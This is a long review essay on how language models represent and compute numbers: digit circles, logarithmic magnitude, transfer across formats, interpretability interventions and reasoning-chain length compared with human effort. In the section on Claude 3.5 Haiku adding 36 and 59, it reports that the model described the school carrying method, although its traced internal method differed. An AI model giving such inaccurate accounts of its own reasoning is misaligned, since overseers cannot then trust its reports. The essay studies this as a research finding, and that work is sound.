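Networks can even look alike before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang report in *Convergence Without Understanding* that networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained networks. They also found that networks are most alike on problems they fail, except in mathematics, where similarity was 0.89 on easy word problems and 0.76 on hard ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so networks that succeed must use similar ones. If so, the demands of the task cause the similarity, and people would share it only to the extent that they use those methods too.

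*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that one can't establish what an internal state represents without considering its function. For example, the last-digit classes look much the same in a network trained on web pages and in one trained only on sums, but the second network's training data contained nothing to connect a numeral such as 7 with seven objects.

### From digits to number words

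Fu and colleagues studied digit tokens, so we can only infer how their results apply to features shared between "7" and "seven". The inference is most plausible for the last-digit features that Gould and colleagues found in Pythia, which digits and number words share. If such a feature depends on co-occurrence for digits, it probably does for words too, but that wouldn't explain how the two come to share a direction.

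Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for number words, which would alter the contexts of "7", "seven" or both and then measure the shared feature. Štefánik and colleagues probed the words "one" to "ten" in models that were already trained. They fitted a wave-based probe to nine of the words and tested it on the tenth, holding out each word in turn. The probe identified between five and eight of the ten words, depending on the model. This suggests that number words have a wave-like arrangement of their own, but not that they share directions with digits.

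The closest study to the missing experiment, *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), concerns tokens in general. The researchers gave every token in a small language model's vocabulary a duplicate and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred. The embeddings of a token and its duplicate ended up with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and those learned by word2vec were even more similar. When the researchers trained the model on language tasks using only one token from each pair, it did equally well with the other. Two signs that appear in the same contexts can therefore come to share a representation through a very simple learning process.

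"7" and "seven" are much less interchangeable than exact duplicate tokens. Even "now" and "Now" are less alike than they seem, since the language model got worse when Schäfer and colleagues merged such pairs into one token. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) extends the duplication method to whole "cloned languages" and treats any sharing between them as an upper limit for real languages. Sharing between cloned number formats should likewise be treated as an upper limit for real formats.

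Experiments on real languages more closely resemble the difference between two number formats. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) removed every mixed-language document from a training set. A score for how well sentences match their translations inside the network fell from 0.66 to 0.43, so mixed text helps a good deal, but some alignment forms without it. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) found that mixing two languages aligned them only if the mixture made sense. Inserting foreign words incoherently did not align the languages, even though it put words from both side by side. This counts against first-order co-occurrence as the cause but is compatible with second-order co-occurrence, because a foreign word acquires the right neighbours only when it appears where its translation would.

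Matching signs and understanding them may also depend on different parts of the training text. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents lowered translation scores by 56 percent but hardly changed scores on understanding and reasoning tests. Similarly, a network may learn to convert between numerals and number words from phrases such as "seven (7) days" in contracts, but learn to compare or add in either format from other text.

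## Whether the shared features encode approximate magnitude or exact digits

Grouping numbers by their last digit helps a network add, and Gould and colleagues found that digits and number words share features that do this. But these features group 7 with 17, whereas Dehaene's number line places 7 next to 8. A feature can therefore work across formats, and carry much of the information a network needs about a number, without resembling the human quantity code.

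An example shows how different the two codes are. If a network places each number *n* at log *n* on a line, 7 is 0.13 from 8 and 0.89 from 17. Suppose it instead places each number on a circle of radius 1 according to its last digit *t*:

(cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10)

On this circle, 7 and 17 are at the same point, while 7 and 8 are 0.62 apart. The table also gives the edit distance, which is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one numeral into the other.

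| Pair | Logarithmic scale | Circle of last digits | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 7 and 17 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 9 | 2.20 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 19 and 20 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |

The two codes should also lead to different mistakes. A system that relies on the logarithmic line should confuse 19 with 20, while one with a separate circle for each digit should sometimes get a single digit wrong and write 29 for 19. A network could have both codes, since its vectors have thousands of entries.

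### Logarithmic distances between number vectors

Hu and colleagues report a nearly perfect distance effect for the numbers 1 to 9, which counts against the simplest digit code, where a network represents only last digits, arranged on a circle. On that circle, 1 is closer to 9 than to 5, so the network would not show an effect that strong.

Hu and colleagues measured the three effects only with digits, although their sentences also contained number words. They plotted the numbers in two dimensions using t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. Digits and words occupy separate regions of the plot, with the numbers in a similar order in each. Hu and colleagues also measured how well the arrangement of digits in one task, such as counting, fits the arrangement in another, such as addition, after shifting, rotating and rescaling. The mismatch averaged 0.010,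 compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. This test did not compare digits with words, so the plot is their only evidence that the two formats share a compressed scale.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a wider range, with 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 written in digits. At all 16 of the later layers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, distances between the internal vectors matched differences between the numbers' logarithms better than differences between the numbers themselves. In Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distance and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain distance. The same pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5 7B.

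Digit structure might have produced this result, because the number of digits in a numeral grows roughly with the logarithm of its value. Cacioli checked for this and found that logarithmic magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances, and the number of digits for only 8 to 15 percent. This check did not test whether the distances depend on which digits a numeral contains, and the sample was poorly suited to detecting that. Of the 17 numbers above 9, 16 end in 0 and the other is 15, so a circular arrangement by last digit would hardly show up. Cacioli had planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth scales fitted badly, which they did not.

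The method of analysis also affects how compressed the scale appears. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six language models short patterns that required repeating a number, with the numbers clustered around powers of ten. They projected each model's vectors onto a single line and measured how the steps between successive powers of ten grew. If each step is β times the last, β is 10 for an evenly spaced number line and 1 for a logarithmic one, and a value below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. They chose the line in two ways, using either the direction along which the vectors vary most or a direction fitted to predict the number.

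| Model | β, direction of most variation | β, direction fitted to the number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only the first method reveals consistent compression. But a β of 2 means that position grows as *n* to the power 0.3, which is still heavily compressed. The methods really conflict only for Mistral, where the second estimate is very uncertain. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also weak, because its direction of most variation barely puts the numbers in order (a rank correlation of 0.41).

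Their control experiment casts more doubt on the magnitude account. They replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, the direction of most variation then ordered the strings with a rank correlation of 0.89. Length alone can evidently produce something like a number line. But in these two models, the line captured about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letters, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

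### Similar vectors and difficult comparisons

In people, similar representations lead to slow comparisons because the activations for 8 and 9 are noisy and overlap.

A transformer has no such noise. The same text always produces the same vectors, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the network uses the same number of layers for 8 and 9 as for 1 and 9. If it stored each number at exactly log *n* and a later layer subtracted one position from the other, the result would be positive whenever the first number was larger, however small the gap. The network would then have a perfect logarithmic scale and no difficulty with close numbers. The vector for 8 does vary from sentence to sentence, which could blur the comparison, but Hu and colleagues removed much of this variation by averaging over sentences. Cosine similarity is therefore a weak proxy for reaction time. It is also high for neighbouring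 numbers in simple word vectors, where Weber's law in word use is enough to explain it.

The network's own pattern of errors is a better substitute. Cacioli asked which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represents the larger number. Llama was right 75 percent of the time when the larger number was 5 percent greater than the smaller, and 89 percent of the time when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated from these data that Llama needs a difference of about 20 percent to tell two numbers apart, which is within the range of 10 to 25 percent reported for people.

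The way Llama's accuracy changed with the difference between the numbers is less humanlike than the estimate. A person who compares numbers on a noisy logarithmic scale, and is right 75 percent of the time when they differ by 20 percent, would be right about 57 percent of the time when they differ by 5 percent and over 99 percent of the time when one is three times the other. Llama did much better than that on the close pairs and much worse on the distant ones. Many of its errors must come from something other than a noisy scale, such as failing to work out "three dozen". The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4 to 36 percent.

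Results from the other models further weaken the link between geometry and behaviour. Qwen's accuracy depended on the ratio between the numbers, as Llama's did. Mistral's depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio, even though its vectors had the same logarithmic arrangement. When the task was to compare two numerals, Llama was right 99.9 percent of the time, but Mistral scored 50 percent because it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers.

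Cacioli also tested whether the networks use the scale to compare numbers, by shifting activations along the direction that best predicted log magnitude. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest and most like a human number line, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. However, the test covered only one direction per layer, found by fitting a probe with 4,096 weights to just 26 numbers, so later layers may use magnitude in a way it missed.

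### Numbers as strings of characters

Language models meet the same digits in prices, telephone numbers and product codes, where size often doesn't matter. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* separates the two uses by asking six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The study's measure of numerical distance amounts to

1 − smaller/larger

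so it depends only on the ratio, as Weber's law requires. It is 0.13 for 7 and 8, and 0.59 for 7 and 17.

On average, this measure alone explained 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21 percent, and the two together explained 73 percent. Using the plain difference instead of the ratio gave a worse fit. Labelling the numbers as integers, in the notation of a programming language, reduced the variance that edit distance could explain to 16 percent, and labelling them as strings raised it to 31 percent. Context therefore changes how much each component contributes, but both remain. For numerals in base 4, Llama 3.1 70B's ratings followed edit distance slightly more closely than numerical distance, although in base 10 they had followed numerical distance much more closely.

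The same mixture affected a practical choice, in which the models had to pick the test tube with the concentration closest to 785 parts per million from one with 685 and one with 791. Turning 785 into 685 takes one character change and turning it into 791 takes two, so a model that relies on spelling will wrongly choose 685. On problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 37 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.02 percent. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47 and 0.4 percent. The error is clearly not inevitable for a network trained on text. GPT-4o almost always chose correctly even though edit distance considerably affected its similarity ratings, so those ratings are a poor guide to the code it uses when a question depends on size.

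### A circle for each digit

The most direct evidence for a digit code comes from errors in arithmetic. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, whereas a network working with approximate magnitudes should produce errors clustered around the right answer. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one.

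Llama was then asked which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, when the two differed in only one digit. It was right for 94 percent of pairs that differed in the units, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. Someone using an analog code should find 121 and 721 far easier to compare than 121 and 127. Llama showed no such distance effect across the three groups, although people show one even when the tens digit alone determines the answer, as in Dehaene's comparisons with 65.

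Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit that maps the model's internal vector to a point on a circle. They then joined the predicted digits to recover whole numbers, testing on numbers left out of training. In base 10, all the digits were right for 91 percent of numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In base 5 the figures were 67 and 72 percent, and in the other bases they were mostly below 20 percent. Llama's tokenizer encodes every number below 1,000 as one token, so it doesn't force the model to separate the digits.

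Levy and Geva used a probe to place the whole number on one large circle, and it was right less than 1 percent of the time. They take this as evidence against a code for value, but they counted only exact answers. An approximate code would also fail this test, since even a person's analog code isn't expected to distinguish 1,523 from 1,524. Their method would miss a compressed scale, and Cacioli's choice of numbers would miss a circular code for last digits.

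Their intervention supports the digit code moderately well. They reversed the activations along the two directions of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit without carrying. Reversing the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. When asked to complete "375 + 0 =", Llama produced exactly the predicted number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and about half the results were at least close to it. A similar intervention based on a straight number line gave the exact result less than 1 percent of the time. But the researchers had to magnify the reversed activations nineteenfold to get these results, and they acknowledge that Llama may have other codes for the same number.

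A small test in their appendix is the most relevant to features shared across formats. They took the probes trained on numerals and applied them, without retraining, to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama. At the best layer, the probes gave the right number for 69 percent of the words. This suggests that numerals and number words share a code for exact digits. Hu and colleagues did not run this kind of transfer test for magnitude. The network could share a digit code without treating both formats as quantities, because English number words mostly spell out the digits, as "forty-seven" does. French would be a harder test because 77 is "soixante-dix-sept", or sixty-ten-seven, so a network would have to convert the words before a probe could find a 7 in the tens place.

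### Exact numbers from overlapping waves

Digit circles are one kind of periodic code. Word frequency alone can produce peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so such peaks don't show that the waves carry exact numbers or that the network uses them.

Štefánik and colleagues used wave-based probes to recover exact numbers from 0 to 999 more than 80 percent of the time at nearly every layer of six language models. Probes trained on all layers but one also worked almost perfectly on the layer left out, unless it was the first or last. The encoding of numbers therefore stays much the same through the middle layers.

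They also took multiplication and division problems that the network had got wrong and pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of the multiplication errors and 42 percent of the division errors. Because the intervention supplied the right answer, it shows that later layers can read the pattern, but not that the network had used it to calculate.

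*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides better evidence of calculation. The 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for sums, months, weekdays and hours fall into groups that each respond with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each group also writes its result to directions with the same period. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 points to the position shared by 2, 12, 22 and so on, while the group with period 100 points a little over a fifth of the way round its circle, near 22, so together they pick out 22. Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in the same part of their layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

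The features also worked outside the task where the researchers found them. The researchers trained probes on ordinary sums and used them to change the total in questions about months, for example from 7 to 6. Llama's answers shifted from July towards June. The edit needed ten times the normal strength, probably because other information in the network counteracted it. Llama arranges the months in a circle at the token where it reads them, but the researchers could not find a circle for the answer at the layer where the addition happens. The circle reappeared several layers later. Like the logarithmic scale in Cacioli's experiment, it was the most striking geometry but not what the network used to compute.

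The periodic code resembles an approximate one in one respect. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only those two, Llama gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer. Evidently the longer waves had narrowed the answer to a small range, and the shortest one helped select the exact number. A long wave thus acts partly like a number line. But it spaces numbers evenly around its circle, so 8 and 9 are as far apart as 1 and 2. To match Weber's law, the probability would also have to spread further from the right answer as the sums grew, which the experiment does not establish.

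The evidence for magnitude and the evidence for exact digits are therefore compatible, and Hu and colleagues found a small example of both in one model. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separates odd from even numbers, whether written as digits or words, is almost at right angles to the direction for magnitude. Knowing that 8 is even and 9 is odd requires an exact code, and the triple-code model assigns this task to the visual digit code. But Dehaene's theory treats the approximate code as the meaning of a number, whereas in the interventions on Llama, exact periodic features had the larger role, at least in addition.

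### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

Addition needs an exact answer, so it may favour an exact code. Comparison is the task in which people are thought to rely on magnitude. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a difficult version of this task, asking which of two lengths or masses was larger when the units could differ, as in 110 cm and 1.2 m.

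Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell steeply as their ratio approached one. This looks just like a ratio effect, and one might infer that the models convert both quantities to a common scale and compare their positions. For two lengths with numerals *r*₁ and *r*₂ and unit sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, the gap on such a scale is

log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂

In base 10, the gap for 110 cm and 1.2 m is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

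Sasaki and colleagues compared this account with one in which a model relies on a weighted sum of separate cues, such as which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, and never combines number and unit. In the example, the cues conflict because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. The table shows how much of the variance in Qwen3 4B's preferences each account explained for metric lengths. In "close pairs", the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

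| Information used for prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the common scale | 69% | 2% |
| Position of each quantity on the common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Which numeral and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The cues explain the ratio effect without a common scale. When the units differ, two quantities can be nearly equal only if the larger numeral goes with the smaller unit, which is also when the cues disagree. The researchers also looked for parts of the network's activations that represent the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. Swapping these parts changed the answers as predicted more often than swapping parts meant to represent each whole quantity, which supports the same account. Swapping the whole-quantity parts still changed the answers as predicted more often than chance, so the models may represent length to some extent.

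This doesn't rule out an analog code for bare numbers, because deciding which numeral is larger means comparing sizes. But it makes a ratio effect weaker evidence for such a code. If conflicting cues can make a network worse at close comparisons, separate cues such as the tens word or the presence of "dozen" could also produce the same pattern with "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

### Sets of objects

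The analog code is also thought to respond to sets of objects. Language models trained only on text take no visual input, so this property is easier to study in networks that process images.

In *Exploring Early Number Abilities With Multimodal Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on 35 tasks based on tests for young children. Each network received a grid of panels containing up to ten objects or a digit, along with an instruction in words, and controlled a hand that could point, grab and move things. It learned by predicting the next action in demonstrations of counting, comparing and sorting. Some tasks required relating digits to sets of objects, such as choosing the larger of a digit and a set.

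The networks averaged 93 percent correct. They were nearly perfect at comparing two sets, two digits, or a digit with a set. They were less accurate, at about 80 percent, when picking out the set that matched a digit or number word. When one set contained 11 to 15 objects, more than in any training example, they still compared sets almost perfectly. Hein and Diepold report size and distance effects for both symbols and sets.

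This is closer to the human pattern than anything in a text-only model, and the networks did not learn it from ordinary human writing. It also does not seem to require text in which small numbers are more common, since Hein and Diepold cite earlier work by Testolin and colleagues that found humanlike effects in networks trained on every number equally often. Such effects may partly reflect the task of judging sets, which people and networks share. A basic response to number may not even require training, since other studies that Hein and Diepold review found units selective for particular numbers of objects in vision networks with random weights.

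Hein and Diepold also trained one network without any digits or number words. It compared two sets about as accurately as the networks that had learned symbols, at 98 to 99 percent, but ordered several sets by size correctly only 64 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the others. It also used more laborious methods to work out how many objects a set contained. Rough comparison seems not to depend on symbols, while more demanding tasks benefit from them. This resembles the division between people's approximate and exact systems, although a single network is weak evidence for it.

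Effects in both formats still don't establish a common code, but Krajcsi's test would be easy to run on networks like these. If the networks represent both formats on one compressed scale, those with a larger distance effect should also have a larger size effect, for digits as well as for sets. Hein and Diepold trained only three networks on the full set of tasks, too few to test for this correlation, but researchers can train many more from different starting points.

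Large vision-language models, by contrast, learn digits mainly from text and sets of objects mainly from pictures. Probes can read object counts from these models, as in *NumerosityVLM*, but those counts could be exact or approximate, and they need not lie on the same scale as the numerals. To show a humanlike code, a probe trained to predict the logarithm of the number of dots would have to work without retraining on digits and number words, with errors that grow in proportion to the number in all three formats.

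## What shared features show about humanlike reasoning

Even if a network kept digits, number words and dots on one compressed scale, it could use that scale in a way that no person does. The last step of the five-step argument therefore needs evidence about how a network gets from a question to an answer, and whether people do so in a similar way. The transfer of skill between formats is a good place to start because people do it with little effort.

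### Whether arithmetic carries over to words

De Varda and colleagues measured this transfer in 13 language models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. Half the problems required a carry. They gave the models every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, each time after one solved example in the same format.

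The researchers also looked for the units that each model relied on in each format. They paired every problem, such as 44 + 22, with a version in which the sign was reversed, 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem:

contribution = (*a* − *a*′) × *g*

Here *a* and *a*′ are the unit's activity on the original and reversed problems, and *g* is how quickly the preference changes as the unit's activity changes. The 1 percent of units with the highest average contribution make up the circuit for that format. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units in both, divided by the number in at least one.

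| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 between circuits of equal size means they share about a quarter of their units. The fraction is about a seventh for Spanish and about an eighth for Italian, whereas two random sets would share about one unit in a hundred.

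The link between overlap and accuracy also held for individual problems. When a problem written in words hardly engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. To test whether the circuit affects the answer, de Varda and colleagues copied its activity from the original problem into the reversed one. This restored more of the original preference on problems the model could solve, and this relationship was much weaker when they copied random units instead.

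These results connect shared units with shared skill, but it's less clear which explains the other. The researchers recorded the units at the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so a model that had found the right answer in some other way might also activate them. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted success about as well as the circuit in English and better than the circuit in Spanish and Italian.

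Digits also had no special role. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the researchers chose problems so that accuracy was 80 percent in every format, the circuit for each format predicted success in all the others. Circuits for word formats best predicted success in other word formats. De Varda and colleagues suggest that all four formats draw on a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees, but they acknowledge that identifying shared units doesn't show what those units compute.

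The accuracy figures come from small base models that had to answer immediately, so they are not the limits of current systems. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or reason in steps. A model that can write out its working could first convert "forty-four" to 44.

### Arithmetic in unfamiliar numerals

Larger models have had a similar problem with digits from other writing systems. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 scripts and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell by about 66 to 87 percent on average compared with standard digits, partly because tokenizers break rare digits into more pieces. But writing a problem in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, still cut the odds of a correct answer to about a seventh in a statistical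 model that controlled for this and excluded Gemini.

On average, the models identified the numerals' script correctly 94 to 96 percent of the time and converted the numbers into standard digits 77 to 92 percent of the time. A person who could do that would convert the numbers and then add them as usual. The models could evidently convert the numbers, but often failed to use this ability when they had to calculate.

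This counts against the idea that a network first converts every format into a common code and then computes in that code. If it did, it should be able to add any numerals it can read. The effects of the remedies also count against this idea. A list matching each unfamiliar digit to a standard one helped most. Naming the script made no difference, but accuracy improved when Reddy and colleagues wrote "plus" or "minus" in a language that uses the script. The language of those words shouldn't matter much once the numbers are in a common code.

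A related test kept standard digits and changed only the punctuation. Of six conventions, the models did worst with the one that writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38. Reddy and colleagues found that digit groups separated by full stops often appear in training text as internet addresses. This fits the co-occurrence view, since the models had seen the notation mainly in contexts unrelated to calculation. Examples of the format improved accuracy by 20 to 60 percent, so the models could often do the arithmetic once the context made the notation clear. The researchers did not test prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and newer models may do better.

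### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Accuracy and feature overlap do not show how a model calculates. Anthropic's researchers examined this directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same 2025 study that found features for "small" and "opposite" shared across languages. They traced which features influenced which others as the model completed "36+59=" without writing out intermediate steps.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. In the first, which handles approximate sizes, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which handles only last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

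Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The approximate path adds the numbers' overall sizes instead of separate columns, so its estimate of 92 already includes any carry. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They attribute the mismatch between this description and the method Claude used to how it learned the two skills. A model can learn to explain column addition from the many explanations in text, but it had to develop its own method to predict the token after "36+59=" in a single pass.

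A defender of the conceptual view can point out that the approximate path uses size in a calculation, which most probes of magnitude have not shown. The feature for 6 and 9 is also more than a memory of the characters "6+9", because it is active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as when the model has to predict the year of a journal volume from the volume's number. The split between approximate and exact paths also resembles the triple-code model, in which people have both a sense of quantity and a store of memorised facts.

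The resemblance is loose, though. The human sense of quantity is too coarse for this method. Even someone whose sense of quantity is among the most precise, who can tell apart numbers that differ by 10 percent, would estimate 36 + 59 to within 5 only about half the time. In the triple-code model, people do multi-digit calculation mainly with the visual digit code, and the model doesn't include a step where they correct a rough total with a separately computed last digit.

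Skeptics of the conceptual view can argue that the last-digit path doesn't require a concept of quantity. The path is equivalent to a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and a network could learn such a table for any ten symbols that followed the same rule. But co-occurrence between pairs of words wouldn't be enough to learn it, because each entry connects two inputs with a third number.

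The mismatch between Claude's method and its explanation matters more for step 5 than either of these points. From the same training, Claude learned to give a human explanation and to use a method that people aren't known to use, so a network's fluent account of carrying is no evidence that it carries. People also misreport how they think, so the mismatch alone doesn't distinguish them from networks. But anyone who has learned column addition can carry out the method they describe, and experimenters can look for signs of that method in how long people take to add.

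The study is limited because the researchers traced features through a simplified replacement for the network, and because other models may add differently. For example, Levy and Geva's results suggest that Llama 3 8B has a separate code for each digit.

### Whether similar effort means similar reasoning

The length of a reasoning model's chain of steps can serve as a substitute for human reaction time, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer. These models are rewarded for correct answers during training and learn to write out steps before answering. The chain can be longer for some problems than for others. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of these chains with the time people took on the same problems.

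Of the study's seven kinds of problem, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that, for the main model, DeepSeek-R1, chain length and human response time correlated at 0.57 on average within each kind of problem and at 0.97 across the seven kinds. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on seven averages and almost any solver would find grid puzzles harder than sums.

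Marin Dujmović objected in a letter to the same journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Hu and Wang, the letter compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, but a bird flaps its wings and a car burns fuel. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the match as a real regularity that needs an explanation. They placed it at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system should spend limited effort on a problem, rather than at the level of the algorithm.

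In a second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) questioned whether chains of thought contribute to a model's answers. They changed the length of the chains that GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed them altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people were slower with two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models write more on hard problems because their training examples were longer for hard problems.

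Hu and Wang reply that the low, medium and high effort settings barely changed the length of the chains on arithmetic, so those settings couldn't show much about the effect of length. This reply doesn't address the condition with no chain at all. If a model can solve a problem just as well without writing a chain, the chain's length can reflect how hard the problem is even if writing the chain isn't what solves it.

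They also tested two models on easier and harder arithmetic problems, where the harder ones involved subtraction, a carry, a third number or a second digit. The harder problems produced longer chains in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of this is expected from any model that copies out the problem, since a third number takes more tokens to write. The carry is a better test because it doesn't lengthen the question. People took significantly longer over carries when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's chains followed the same pattern.

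Hu and Wang take this as evidence that chains track fine details of human difficulty in each format. The evidence is weaker than that, because an effect can be significant in one format and not the other without differing reliably between them. Chains may also be longer when there is a carry simply because carrying is an extra step in written column addition, and a model that writes out the school method will write that step down. The two-path method in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such step.

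Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to remove such clues by using everyday stories instead of sums and logic puzzles. In the study, 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. After controlling for text length, chain length still correlated with people's response time in all seven reasoning models, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. It also correlated in DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, and the difference between V3 (0.20) and the reasoning model R1 (0.33) was not significant.

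People and models tended to fail on the same stories too. Human accuracy was 82.5 percent on the items that R1 got right and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. With two options, 47.8 percent is no better than guessing, so some of the stories R1 got wrong may have had no clear answer. An ambiguous story would slow down both people and models, even if they reasoned in different ways. Arthur does not claim a shared mechanism and describes the match as an empirical phenomenon that might come from similar constraints on people and models.

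The best evidence against a shared process comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found that people and all five reasoning models spent more effort on harder problems, as in the earlier work. On the same problem, however, the models wrote more on wrong attempts than on right ones, whereas people spent less time on wrong attempts. People seem to give up or answer hastily where the models carry on. A correlation across problems can't show this difference because it averages over the attempts.

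The match also fails on some visual tasks. *MentisOculi* (2026) gave visual puzzles at several levels of difficulty to people and to Gemini 3. People took longer as the puzzles got harder, but Gemini's token use did not rise between the third level and the fifth.

### Marr's three levels

Much of this dispute is about which kind of similarity the evidence concerns. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level describes its representations and the steps that transform them. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds prices whether it works in decimal or binary and whether it is made of cogs or transistors.

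The sum 36 + 59 shows how a person and a network can agree at one level and differ at the next.

| Level | Person using the school method | Claude 3.5 Haiku, answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Finds the sum, 95 | Finds the sum, 95 |
| Algorithmic | Adds digits column by column and carries | Combines an approximate size with a last digit |
| Implementation | Neurons | Numerical operations on computer chips |

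Agreement at the computational level says little about the algorithm, since every correct method of addition gives 95.

Shared units also don't show that a model follows the same procedure across formats, because it might use the same units for different steps in different formats, or carry out the same step with different units. In Marr's terms, de Varda and colleagues studied parts of the implementation, and they cite Marr when they explain why they can't say which algorithm those parts carry out. But if a problem in words fails to engage the units that a model uses for digits, the model is unlikely to solve it, so the units help predict where a skill will fail to transfer.

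At the algorithmic level, shared features are evidence about a network's representations, not its steps. Representations do limit the steps, because they make some information easier to use. Features for last digits help with addition but are of little help in judging which of two numbers is larger, while a logarithmic scale helps with that comparison but is of little help with addition. We can therefore make a reasonable guess from a network's features about which operations will be easy for it, but finding out which operations it performs requires an intervention. Swapping activations between problems, as Juan and colleagues did, can show that later layers use a feature, but not how the network produced it.

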